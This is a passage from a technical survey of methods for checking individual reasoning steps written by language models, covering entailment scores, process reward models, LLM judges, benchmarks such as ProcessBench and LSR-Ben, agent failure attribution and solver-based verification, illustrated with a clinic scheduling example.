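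*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) splits each step into claims. In one of its examples, a model wrote that the moon is a kind of moon and the earth is a kind of planet, so both are planets. The first two claims are premises and the last is the conclusion. One score for the step is the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. A weaker test, used between steps, checks whether the conclusion contradicts any earlier conclusion or anything in the source. A separate score estimates how much the step helps a model to predict the final answer. On each score, the whole solution gets the value of its worst step.

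This division misses the error in step 3, whose premises are in other steps. The entailment test applies only to premises within the sentence, and step 3 contains none, while the test across steps finds no contradiction. To catch the error, a supervisor would have to collect the premises from steps 1 and 2 and then require that they entail step 3.

### How well the early scores agreed with people

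ROSCOE and ReCEval are now mainly of historical interest, but their results show why success on artificial errors is weak evidence of success on real ones. Golovneva and colleagues tested the ROSCOE scores on two kinds of data. They made the first by taking existing reference solutions and adding errors to some of them by rule, for example by repeating a step or shuffling the numbers. For the second, five expert annotators marked the errors in reasoning that language models had written for arithmetic problems, questions about a paragraph and commonsense questions.

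The researchers measured agreement with Somers' *D*. For a random pair of solutions, one with a particular error and one without, *D* is the probability that the sound solution scores higher minus the probability that the faulty one does. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A value of 0.36 means the score orders a pair correctly 68% of the time, counting ties as half correct.

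On six sets of damaged solutions, the best ROSCOE scores based on embeddings reached between 0.76 and 1.00. The 1.00 was for finding repeated steps, which similarity is well suited to detect. On the five sets of model-written reasoning, the best scores reached between 0.41 and 0.82. Even this lower range overstates their overall performance, because it counts only the type of error that each score detected best.

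Prasad and colleagues compared the two systems on more specific errors. They planted errors in EntailmentBank's chains of deductions about science. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and DROP, which asks questions about a paragraph, they used ROSCOE's annotations of model-written solutions. A hallucination here is a statement that the source doesn't contain and that is irrelevant or wrong.

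| Data and what the score should detect | ROSCOE, embedding alignment | ROSCOE, contradiction | ReCEval, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, planted negations | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| EntailmentBank, planted hallucinations | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| GSM8K, logical errors | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K, overall quality | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| DROP, logical errors | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
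| DROP, overall quality | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The contradiction classifier found planted negations far better than embeddings did. It was poor at finding hallucinations, probably because an invented statement usually contradicts nothing. All three scores were weak at detecting logical errors that language models made. ReCEval scored 0.25 on these errors in GSM8K, which means it ordered about 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored only 0.24 on arithmetic errors in GSM8K, for which Prasad and colleagues suggest using a calculator.

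In other experiments, Prasad and colleagues found that checking each conclusion only against the step just before it reduced the correlation for planted negations from 0.90 to 0.79, so a contradiction check should cover all the earlier steps. The entailment score also depends heavily on separating premises from conclusions correctly. For planted hallucinations it reached 0.71 with an automatic split and 0.89 with the correct one. The researchers assume throughout that the text contains the knowledge a reader needs, which would often be untrue of advice to a clinic's manager.

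### Comparing a step with an expected one

The supervising layer can also compare a step with the one expected at that point. Someone has to supply the expected step, either by taking it from a reference solution or by writing it from scratch.

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026) gives a language model the question, a reference solution, the answer to check and five worked examples. For each step of the answer, the model first identifies the relevant sentences in the question, the relevant steps of the reference, and any other steps of the answer it needs. It then explains whether the step is correct, labels it, and can name the type of error. A step can match several reference steps, because some writers combine steps that others write separately. About 20% of the steps that the researchers labelled by hand needed this kind of match.

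Rizvi and colleagues compared the labels with human ones on 30 solutions from GSM8K and 56 from MATH, a set of harder school competition problems. With Llama 3 8B as the checker, 87.5% of the labels agreed with the human ones on GSM8K and 76.2% on MATH. An older method, which uses an entailment-style model to match each step to a single reference step, reached 75.6% on GSM8K, a figure they took from an earlier paper. This is one of the few recent comparisons to include an entailment-style model on model-written reasoning, but it doesn't separate the effect of using that model from the effect of allowing only one match.

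When SPARE labelled a step as incorrect, it was right more than 80% of the time, but it missed about 30% of the incorrect steps. Models trained on these labels to score steps also tended to miss errors. One accepted 92% of the sound solutions in the MATH part of ProcessBench but found only 6% of the first errors.

The clinic's manager has no reference solution for a new question, but might have a consultant's analysis of a similar clinic. Step 2 would correspond to the consultant's count of missed early appointments, though the figures would differ. Step 3 would correspond to the consultant's division of missed early appointments by all early appointments, which would make it obvious that the writer had skipped the division. The comparison can only be as good as the reference. Rizvi and colleagues used clean references and left tests with faulty references for later work.

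Without a reference, the supervising layer can have a model produce the expected step. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, did this with four separate requests to a language model:

1. State in one sentence what the step is trying to do.
2. Pick out the earlier steps and the parts of the question that it relies on.
3. Do the same thing again from those inputs alone, without seeing the original step.
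4. Compare the two results and decide whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

In one example, a solution correctly reaches the equation 6*x* = *x*² + *y*² and then rewrites it as a circle with centre (3/2, 0) and radius 3/2. To check this step, the model first identifies its aim, completing the square, and the only information it needs, the equation. It then redoes the step and gets a circle with centre (3, 0) and radius 3. The two results contradict each other, so the original step is probably wrong.

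The method is meant to avoid two weaknesses of asking a model directly whether a step is correct. Models are trained more on solving problems than on checking solutions, and a model that reads a mistake is likely to repeat it. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 to verify whole solutions to MATH problems, it accepted all of them, right or wrong.

Miao and colleagues compared several ways of checking solutions to 100 multiple-choice mathematics questions, using GPT-3.5. They scored each by averaging the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected, so guessing gets 50%. Checking the whole solution at once reached 55.0%, and checking each step directly reached 57.2%. When the model first identified the step's aim and inputs and then looked for errors, it reached 63.1%, or 64.2% with a worked example. The full method, which redoes the step and compares the result with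 the original, reached 66.7%. Most of the improvement came from isolating what the step depends on. With so few questions, the last few percentage points of improvement are less certain, and the model is several generations old.

In step 2 of the clinic example, the aim is to find how many missed appointments were early. A fresh query to the clinic's records would return 108, which supports the step. Step 3 is harder to check. If the model describes the aim as "compare how often patients miss early and late appointments", a careful second attempt will find that the total number of early appointments is missing. If the model writes the conclusion into the aim, as can happen with a badly worded milestone, the second attempt will probably agree with the first. The second attempt could also confuse the percentages on its own, and the repeated mistake would then count as support.

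Using a different model for the second attempt may reduce that risk. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 write two solutions to each problem, then weighted the solutions by checks from either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 itself. GPT-3.5's checks led to more correct answers on the two easier sets of problems, but fewer on MATH. Miao and colleagues attribute the advantage to less correlated errors, though the differences on the easier sets were only 1.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

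A mismatch is also weaker evidence of an error in prose than in arithmetic. Miao and colleagues included the label "not directly related" because even an equation can have several valid simplifications. Two competent advisers might write quite different sentences after step 2, and the difference wouldn't show that either was wrong.

### When readers disagree about what follows

All these comparisons depend on there being a correct verdict, which is sometimes doubtful for sentences in ordinary language. Much NLI research uses the looser, everyday sense of entailment, which depends on what a typical reader would conclude, but readers differ in what they know and in how much they think a writer has implied.

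Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether the differences were just careless labelling. They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets and asked 50 people to judge each pair by moving a slider from "definitely not true" through a neutral middle to "definitely true", instead of choosing a label. The researchers removed workers whose answers were consistently out of line with everyone else's or who gave too few usable answers, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgments each.

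If disagreement were only noise, the judgments for a pair should cluster around one value, the true answer. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten judgments and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one allowing a single cluster and the other allowing several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten judgments. One cluster was enough for most pairs. But where the two models differed, the one with several clusters usually predicted better, so the ten judgments had split in much the same way as the rest. The disagreement also persisted when the researchers collected more ratings and when they varied the amount of context.

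The clinic's step 3 could produce this kind of split. "Patients miss early appointments more often" can mean that a larger share of early appointments are missed, which doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2. It can also mean that more of the missed appointments are early ones, which does follow, since 108 is more than 72. Two annotators could therefore give opposite labels without either making a mistake. Only the claim about rates would support opening later, so the supervising layer should return the sentence to the writer to clarify which meaning was intended. *From Disagreement to Understanding (2025)* argues for detecting this kind of ambiguity in NLI.

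But some disagreements are mistakes. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing (2020)* describes inference questions that typically had only one correct label, but on which annotators disagreed because they had difficulty imagining a different scenario. Once the writer has confirmed that step 3 is about rates, anyone who still thinks it follows is making the same mistake, because they haven't imagined a clinic with 600 early appointments.

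When people disagree about a label, a checker can predict the spread of their judgments instead of giving a single label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend evaluating models on this, and *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings (2026)* takes up a similar task. A supervisor could take a predicted even split as a sign that a sentence needs rewording. An ordinary classifier's probabilities are not a substitute for this prediction. A 60% probability of entailment doesn't mean that 60% of readers would agree, since Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the uncertainty of the best models of the time didn't reflect human disagreement.

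Even a perfect prediction of readers' judgments would not show whether the argument is valid. If nine out of ten readers confused the two percentages, a checker that predicted their judgments exactly would report 90% support for an invalid inference.

### When the cheap tests are worth running

Embeddings and NLI classifiers are useful on long documents, where a person or a large model can't examine every pair of passages. For a report of 50 steps, a program computes 50 embeddings and can then compare them almost instantly. A small NLI classifier can check all 1,225 pairs of steps for contradictions. SelfCheck would need 200 requests to a language model for the same report, so it makes more sense to save it for the steps the recommendation depends on.

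The supervising layer can use the embeddings to pick out steps that are far from the question and its sources, and steps that nearly repeat each other. It can use the classifier to find contradictions, such as one paragraph of the clinic's report putting most missed appointments before 10:00 and another putting most after. A person or a stronger checker should then read the flagged passages, because a relevant step may look unrelated when it introduces a new fact.

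A fixed threshold is risky. Golovneva and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.95 separated damaged from sound solutions in one dataset but would have marked nearly everything in another as damaged. It is safer to set the threshold using examples of the same kind of work, or to read the lowest-scoring steps first.

A supervisor shouldn't use these tests to certify an inference, because an unsupported step such as step 3 can pass both.

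## Using a language model to judge each step

Unlike a similarity score or an entailment label, a language model's judgment can include a reason. For example, the model can check step 3 of the clinic's answer against the earlier steps, point out that the number of early appointments is missing, and explain why that matters. But it can also make the same mistakes as the writer, so a supervisor needs to know how it learned to judge steps and how often its judgments are right.

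### Written verdicts and scores

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the task, the steps and some instructions, then writes a critique and a verdict. It needs no special training, and a supervisor can change what it looks for by rewriting the instructions.

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as taking a problem and steps 1 to *t* and outputting *r<sub>t</sub>*, the probability that step *t* is correct. In the paper's version, a special marker follows each step, and a small network converts the model's internal state at that marker into the probability. The PRM can score every step in one pass, but it gives no reasons, so a supervisor can't tell whether a low score reflects an error or a less fluent style, which some step scorers penalize.

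The scores also give a probability for the position of the first error:

P(first error at step *j*) = *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub> × … × *r*<sub>*j*−1</sub> × (1 − *r<sub>j</sub>*).

Suppose a PRM gives the clinic's five steps probabilities of being correct of 0.98, 0.95, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is then 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.65. The probability that there is no error is the product of all five numbers, about 0.06. Developers train the model to give a high probability that the first error is at the step labeled as the first error. They usually ignore later steps because it is unclear whether steps that build on an error are wrong too.

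Some researchers use the same name for a model that estimates how likely the writer is to reach the correct final answer from a given point. This estimate can be high after a wrong step, because the writer may notice the error and recover, and a correct but pointless step may not raise it. Only the first definition makes sense for the clinic, where nobody has a correct final answer to compare with.

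The two kinds of judge overlap, because developers can also train a PRM to write its verdicts as text, with or without an explanation.

### What a verdict should contain

From the bare verdict "incorrect", the writer can't tell what to fix and the supervisor has nothing to check. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) requires the judge to describe each fault, list the steps it affects, rate its severity (neutral, minor, major or fatal) and give evidence from the text. The judge must also rewrite any comment that could apply unchanged to a different problem.

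In one of their examples, a solution to an olympiad problem includes the false claim that every root of an equation except 1 has an absolute value below 1. The judge names the step, quotes the claim and gives a counterexample. In the simplest case, the equation factors as (*r* − 1)(*r* + 2) = 0, so −2 is also a root. A reader who knows some algebra can confirm this without trusting the judge.

A verdict on the clinic's step 3 could use a similar format, with extra fields for what the step relies on and what would establish whether it is correct.

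| Field | Verdict on step 3 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Patients miss a larger share of early appointments than of later ones |
| Relies on | Steps 1 and 2 |
| Question | If steps 1 and 2 are true, must step 3 be true? |
| Fault | Step 2 gives the share of missed appointments that were early, not the share of early appointments that patients missed |
| Evidence | "Of those 180, 108 (60%) were before 10:00", followed by "So" |
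| Counterexample | With 600 early appointments, both rates are 18% |
| Verdict | Does not follow |
| Severity | Fatal, because steps 4 and 5 rely on it |
| What would settle it | The number of early appointments |

The verdict comes after the evidence because a language model writes from beginning to end. If it starts with the verdict, the explanation may only justify that verdict. Step 3 may still be true even if the verdict is "does not follow", and the manager can check it against the clinic's records.

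Asking for this much detail does not seem to lower accuracy much. On a benchmark of olympiad-level solutions, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with a short prompt and 83.9 with the detailed one, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could use the descriptions, but did not check whether the descriptions were accurate. Nemotron 3 Super wrote 64 solutions to each of 30 competition problems, and a panel of other models flagged faults in 877 of the 1,920 solutions. The model then retried each flagged problem. It answered 71.2% correctly when it was told only which steps the panel had flagged, and 76.2% when it was also given the descriptions and severities.

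In the same experiment, the panel flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with a wrong final answer, but also 505 of the 1,536 with a right one. Presumably, some of the 505 contained real faults that did not affect the answer, and others were false alarms. A supervisor without the correct answers would have to read all 877 flagged solutions.

### Training labels when nobody knows the answer

Developers need labelled steps to train a PRM, and some ways of getting them are impossible for work like the clinic's.

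People can label the steps themselves. An early example is OpenAI's PRM800K (2023), a set of human labels for the steps of model-written mathematics solutions. Human labelling works even when no answer is known, because an expert who doesn't know the best opening hours can still see that step 3 doesn't follow. But it is slow. For *LSR-Ben*, a set of labelled solutions by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), three people with relevant training read each solution, which took about ten minutes and cost about $2 per person. The researchers still had to discard about 15% of the solutions, including those on which the three could not reach a majority even after discussing their reasons.

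Math-Shepherd replaces the labellers with sampled continuations. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and a program counts how many attempts end in the known answer. If six of eight do, the step could get a score of 0.75. This method can't check the steps in the clinic example, which has no known answer. If six of eight continuations from step 3 recommended opening at 10:00, the count would measure only how consistent the model is.

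Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, use agreement among repeated checks instead:

1. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks each solution 16 times without seeing the right answer. Each time, it marks every step as correct or incorrect.
3. For each step, a program takes the verdict that most of the 16 checks gave.
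4. The program randomly picks one check that matches the majority on every step and keeps it as a training example.
5. The researchers train another copy of Qwen2.5-14B on about 63,000 of these examples, so that it learns to write such checks itself.

The trained model scored 67.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution. It scored 63.9 when its training examples came from a single check per solution, and 66.4 when the checking model had seen the right answer. Agreement between checks was therefore about as useful as knowing the answer. However, it appears from the paper's description that the model with the answer checked each solution only once, so 16 checks with the answer might have led to a higher score. A version trained to explain each verdict scored slightly lower, at 65.7, but a person can examine its explanations.

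Voting removes only the errors that the checking model makes less than half the time. Suppose the model wrongly accepts step 3 in 30% of independent checks. The chance that a majority of 16 checks (nine or more) accepts the step is then about 3%. If the model wrongly accepts it in 70% of checks, that chance rises to about 93%. Voting could therefore easily produce a confident wrong label when the confusion is common, as the one in step 3 is.

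Gadetsky and colleagues avoid written checks altogether and use next-token probabilities. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and they use this to ask how plausible a particular set of labels is:

1. Take a solution and guess where the first error is, for instance at step 3.
2. Write a plus sign after each step before the guess and a minus sign after the guessed step. The clinic's answer becomes step 1, plus, step 2, plus, step 3, minus.
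3. Feed this text to a language model and read off the probability that it gave to each sign, compared with the opposite sign.
4. Add the logarithms of these probabilities to get a score for the guess.
5. Do this for several solutions in one long text, so that the earlier ones and their signs act as examples for the later ones.
6. Train a PRM to choose positions that get high scores.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a plus after step 1, 0.8 to a plus after step 2 and 0.6 to a minus after step 3. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the guess that the first error is in step 3 gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. If the model also gives a probability of 0.5 to a plus after each of steps 4 and 5, the guess that there is no error gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.072. The model's probabilities therefore make the first guess six times as plausible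 as the second.

Scoring several solutions together can produce a high score regardless of where the errors are if all the solutions have the same label, probably because the model is just continuing a pattern. The researchers added a correction for this. They also rewarded the PRM for keeping some uncertainty during training, so that it wouldn't settle on one answer too early.

The table compares the trained PRM with the same underlying model, Qwen2.5-14B, scoring each solution separately without training.

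| Mathematics problems in ProcessBench | Untrained model, one solution at a time | Trained PRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH (school competitions) | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The average of 48 is far below the 67.5 that Rahman and colleagues reached starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model, although their labels came from a larger model that wrote out its checks. The model with the lower score was worse at finding errors but still good at choosing between answers. When it picked the best of eight solutions, its choice was correct 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for PRMs trained on human labels or known answers.

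Neither method needs a known answer, so a developer could apply both to clinic reports. But the researchers trained and tested both only on mathematics, where they could check the labels against known errors. For advice, agreement between checks might show only that a claim sounds reasonable to the model. Even within mathematics, automatic labels don't always work. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a PRM trained on another kind of inferred label, and concludes that real step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors.

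### Showing the judge only what a step relies on

A supervisor can also improve a judge by changing what it reads, for example by showing it only the step and its premises. Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains (2025) does this, and is the method called PARC in the comparison of step sizes.

To check step 3 of the clinic's answer, the judge would be given steps 1 and 2 and asked whether step 3 must be true if they are. It would not see the recommendation, because reading it might make the missing comparison look like a minor detail. In a long report, leaving out irrelevant text would also make the judge less likely to lose track of the two percentages. SelfCheck's results suggest that this helps, since most of its improvement came from isolating what each step depends on.

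The method also separates a bad inference from a good inference with a bad premise. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) scores judges on whether they find the source of an error instead of a later step where its effects appear. A judge that reads the clinic's whole answer may object to the forecast in step 4 because a cut of more than half looks too large. If it sees only the premises for each step, it has to check whether step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and whether step 4 would follow if step 3 were true. Neither inference holds, so correcting step 3 won't be enough to repair step 4.

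The risk is choosing the wrong premises. If a footnote gives the number of early appointments but is left out of the premises, the judge will reject a sound comparison. Fang and colleagues suspected that this weakness explained why their own method beat PARC. For prose, a cautious compromise is to show the judge everything before the step and ask it to list the premises it used. If it rejects a step because a premise is missing, a program can search the rest of the document for that premise before anyone acts on the verdict.

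### How well judges find errors in mathematics

ProcessBench is the most common test in these papers. Its 3,400 solutions come from 12 models, and some of them contain no errors. A judge has to name the first wrong step that experts marked, or say that the whole solution is correct. Researchers calculate the share *a* of faulty solutions in which it finds the exact step and the share *b* of sound solutions that it accepts, then take their harmonic mean, as in the experiment with triangles of sums:

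F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

If a judge accepts 90% of sound solutions but finds only 40% of the errors, the harmonic mean of the two rates is about 55%, well below their simple average of 65%.

Among the judges that Sun and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest ProcessBench score, 84.4. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 81.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1. All three used extended reasoning. The best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues were still comparing their model with GPT-4o, which scored 61.9.

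Hard2Verify is a more difficult test, with 200 solutions to open-ended problems from advanced mathematics competitions. Human annotators labelled every step, and about four in ten steps are wrong. The usual measure is a balanced F1, which combines the share of wrong steps that the judge flags with the share of correct steps that it accepts. Wang and colleagues report these results for single judges using their detailed prompt:

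| Judge | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

They also cite the benchmark's original results, in which even the strongest PRMs scored only between 35 and 60. A PRM can therefore score almost as well as a frontier model on ProcessBench but do much worse on longer, harder solutions. These language models have successors, so the scores are more useful for comparing kinds of judge than for estimating the best performance available.

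Claude Opus 4.6 mostly lost points by overlooking errors. About 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong, but it found only 62.5% of the wrong steps. Reading the same work several times helps catch more errors. In one experiment, three runs of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, judged each solution independently, then discussed their findings under a moderator. The moderator, another run of the same model, saw the discussion but not the solution. The final verdicts scored 82.3, compared with 69.3 for the best single run. Although this took many more requests, it cost about 6 cents per solution, compared with 40 cents for one reading by Opus.

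Most of the gain came from collecting more findings, not from the discussion. Accepting every fault that any judge reported scored better than discussion in two of the six panels of judges and worse in the other four. Requiring a majority to flag the same step did much worse, finding only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, because judges rarely flagged the same ones. A supervisor who most wants to avoid missing faults should therefore start with the combined list and have someone remove the false alarms.

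### Science and logic

Sun and colleagues built LSR-Ben to test whether these abilities extend beyond mathematics. It has 3,595 solutions to problems in biology, physics, chemistry, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. The task and the F1 measure are the same as in ProcessBench. The table gives the average over the nine subjects.

| Judge | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
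| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM | 51.5 | 34.1 |

Every judge scored lower, and the PRM that was best at mathematics lost more than half its score. VersaPRM, a much smaller model also trained on other subjects, came close to that PRM's score on LSR-Ben despite being far weaker at mathematics. This suggests that a PRM for clinic reports would need training examples from that kind of work.

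Part of the drop may come from the length of the solutions rather than their subject. Solutions in LSR-Ben average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, so a judge has more chances to raise a false alarm before it reaches the real error. The lowest of Gemini's nine scores was on deduction (50.1), where solutions averaged 21 steps. Its next lowest were on analogies (52.5) and then chemistry (56.5), where almost half the errors were miscalculations.

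Sun and colleagues also separated two ways a judge can fail on a faulty solution. It can flag a sound step before the first real error, or it can accept every step up to and including that error. The four best PRMs flagged a sound step too early in 23% of faulty solutions and accepted the first error in 53%. For the four best general language models, with extended reasoning off, the figures were 29% and 27%. GPT-5.5 flagged sound steps too early particularly often, in 42% of faulty solutions.

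The miss rates also depended on the type of error. The PRMs missed 67% of errors that came from wrong outside knowledge, such as a false statement about biology, while the general models missed 29%. The general models did worst on miscalculations, missing 36%, but a supervisor can avoid most of these misses by sending arithmetic to a calculator. For the clinic, a general model is the safer choice for checking a claim such as "patients who miss early appointments usually work shifts", because judging it takes knowledge that isn't in the text.

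These results come from questions with known answers, many of them from multiple-choice exams. The researchers also removed solutions in which the annotators found no fault but the final answer was wrong, which is sensible for a benchmark but excludes some of the cases that are hardest to judge. Wang and colleagues included a broader test, DeltaBench, which covers science, programming and general reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 on it, and the panel of three gpt-oss-120b runs scored 61.5. Neither set contains open recommendations like the clinic's, whose quality depends partly on what the manager values.

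### Finding the failing step in a record of actions

When language models act as agents, the steps to judge are actions, such as searching a database or sending a message to another agent. *Who&When*, a 2025 dataset, contains records of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent and step that caused each failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

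Current models do better. In *CatchBench* (2026), judges read the record of a failed run and name one decisive step. GPT-5.5 chose correctly in 45.2% of cases, and repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. The best method that used only the structure of the record reached 21.1%. *AgenTracer* reports that a small model, with 8 billion parameters, also outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on *Who&When* after training on failed runs with labelled causes.

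But these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing where the labelled steps tend to be. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared judges with rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On the part of *Who&When* where a program designed the agent teams, always naming the first step was right 15.9% of the time. Published methods range from 12.5%, which is worse than this rule, to 51.6%.

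The comparison also covered failed runs in which an agent served simulated airline and shop customers. In one set of shop conversations, the rule of always naming the last step was right 96% of the time. GPT-4o did worse than this rule on every set where agents mostly failed by giving up.

The reason is how the researchers had to define the labels. A program replayed each run and looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer achieve the customer's goal. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%, had such a change. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while the goal was still achievable. No action had caused these failures, so by convention the researchers labeled the point where the agent gave up.

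A judge that looks for a cause will usually name an earlier step. When the researchers told another judge, Mistral Small 24B, about the convention, its accuracy on one set of airline conversations rose from 41% to 85%, so much of its apparent failure had come from interpreting "the failing step" differently. Always naming the last step was still slightly more accurate, at 88%.

The clinic's answer has the same problem, because its main fault is a missing count. A judge could blame step 2, where the count should have appeared, or step 3, the first step that requires it. Both choices are reasonable, so it would be unfair to penalise a judge for either. It is clearer to record that the work hasn't reached milestone A, which requires the counts, and then list the steps that depend on it. Naming a single failing step is also misleading when a record has several independent errors. Naagarajan and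 Streif report that in one collection of 143 agent records, 81% had more than one marked error.

Judging whether an agent succeeded can be just as difficult from the text alone. In the customer-service runs, Mistral Small 24B called 99% of runs failures, and ranking the runs by its confidence in that verdict separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of the database, and a successful conversation could end with the same polite handover as a failed one. A judge in this position needs the records specified as evidence in the milestone rather than a longer prompt.

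Some researchers plant the errors themselves to avoid arguments about labels. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then introduces a fault, producing 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* similarly uses 225 sound chains of medical reasoning and 225 damaged copies. These sets make it clear which step a judge should find, but planted errors may be easier to notice than those models make unprompted, as the early similarity and entailment scores showed.

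### Testing a judge on the work at hand

Because scores vary so much between subjects, a supervisor should test a judge on examples of the work it will check. This doesn't take a large benchmark. For PRMs that output a number, Sun and colleagues used 40 labelled solutions per subject, half of them sound, to choose the score below which a step counts as wrong.

The clinic's manager could ask an experienced colleague to mark 40 past analyses in the same way. The judge should assess them without seeing the marks, and the manager should count misses and false alarms separately. The manager could also check how often a fixed guess, such as "the last step", would have matched the colleague's marks. With 20 sound and 20 faulty examples, each mistake by the judge changes either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate by five percentage points. The manager can therefore use the test to detect a judge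 that misses half the errors, but not to reliably distinguish one that finds 80% from one that finds 85%.

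## Translating steps into logic

The clinic's answer as a whole has no formal specification, but each step in it can have a small one, which is that the step must be true if the earlier statements are true. A language model first translates the statements into a logical language, a process researchers call autoformalization. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then tests the step. Similar wording can lead a language model to mix up the clinic's two percentages, but it doesn't affect the solver.

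### How a solver tests a step

Most of these methods use first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things, their properties and their relations. It gives fixed meanings to words such as "not", "if", "every" and "some". Solvers such as Z3 can also handle numbers.

For steps 1 and 2, the translation would state that there were 1,000 appointments, that patients missed 180 of them, and that 108 of those were early. If *N* is the number of early appointments, step 3 becomes

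108 / *N* > 72 / (1,000 − *N*).

The translation must also include facts that readers take for granted. For example, patients can't miss more appointments than they have, which limits *N* to between 108 and 928.

The solver then runs two searches. It first adds the opposite of step 3 to the earlier statements and looks for a value of *N* that makes all of them true. If no value worked, step 3 would follow from the earlier statements. But 800 works, so it doesn't. The solver then replaces the opposite with step 3 itself and searches again. This time 300 works, so step 3 doesn't contradict the earlier statements.

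| Earlier statements plus the step's opposite | Earlier statements plus the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot all be true | Can all be true | Entailed |
| Can all be true | Cannot all be true | Contradicted |
| Can all be true | Can all be true | Open |
| Cannot all be true | Cannot all be true | The earlier statements contradict each other |

Searching with the opposite of the step is called proof by refutation. The first three verdicts correspond to the labels in natural language inference, but the verdicts don't depend on what a reader would conclude. The value 800 is also a counterexample that the manager can check with a calculator. The last row matters because any statement follows from contradictory statements, so a checker that ran only the first search would accept every step after a contradiction.

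### VeriCoT and the missing premises

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, apply this test to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Their method, VeriCoT, keeps a list of accepted formulas, which starts empty, and takes the steps in order:

1. A language model translates the step. It tries to use only the terms in earlier formulas and adds new ones if it needs them. If repeated attempts fail, the method marks the step as untranslatable.
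2. The solver tests whether the accepted formulas contradict the step. If they do, the method records a contradiction and goes on to the next step.
3. The solver tests whether the accepted formulas entail the step. If they do, the step joins the list.
4. If the step is open, a language model proposes the missing premises, using the question, the source documents or common sense, and translates them. The solver discards any that contradict the accepted formulas, then tests whether the step follows with the help of the rest.
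5. If the step still doesn't follow, the method marks it as ungrounded.
6. Optionally, a language model judges the added premises. For a premise taken from a document, it checks whether the document supports it. For a common-sense premise, it checks whether the premise is acceptable in context.

The chain passes only if every step follows from premises found this way. In Feng and colleagues' main example, the question is whether a boy called Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

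| Step | Premise that the method adds | Origin of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob | The same statement | The question |
| 2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| 3. A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | The source document |
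| 4. Charlie qualifies | None | |

The formula for step 2 is age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. No accepted formula includes age, so the step is open until the model supplies the common-sense premise that age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birthYear(*x*) for every person *x* and year *y*. Step 2 then follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18. Step 3 follows from the document's rule because anyone 18 or younger is under 21, and step 4 follows from the first three.

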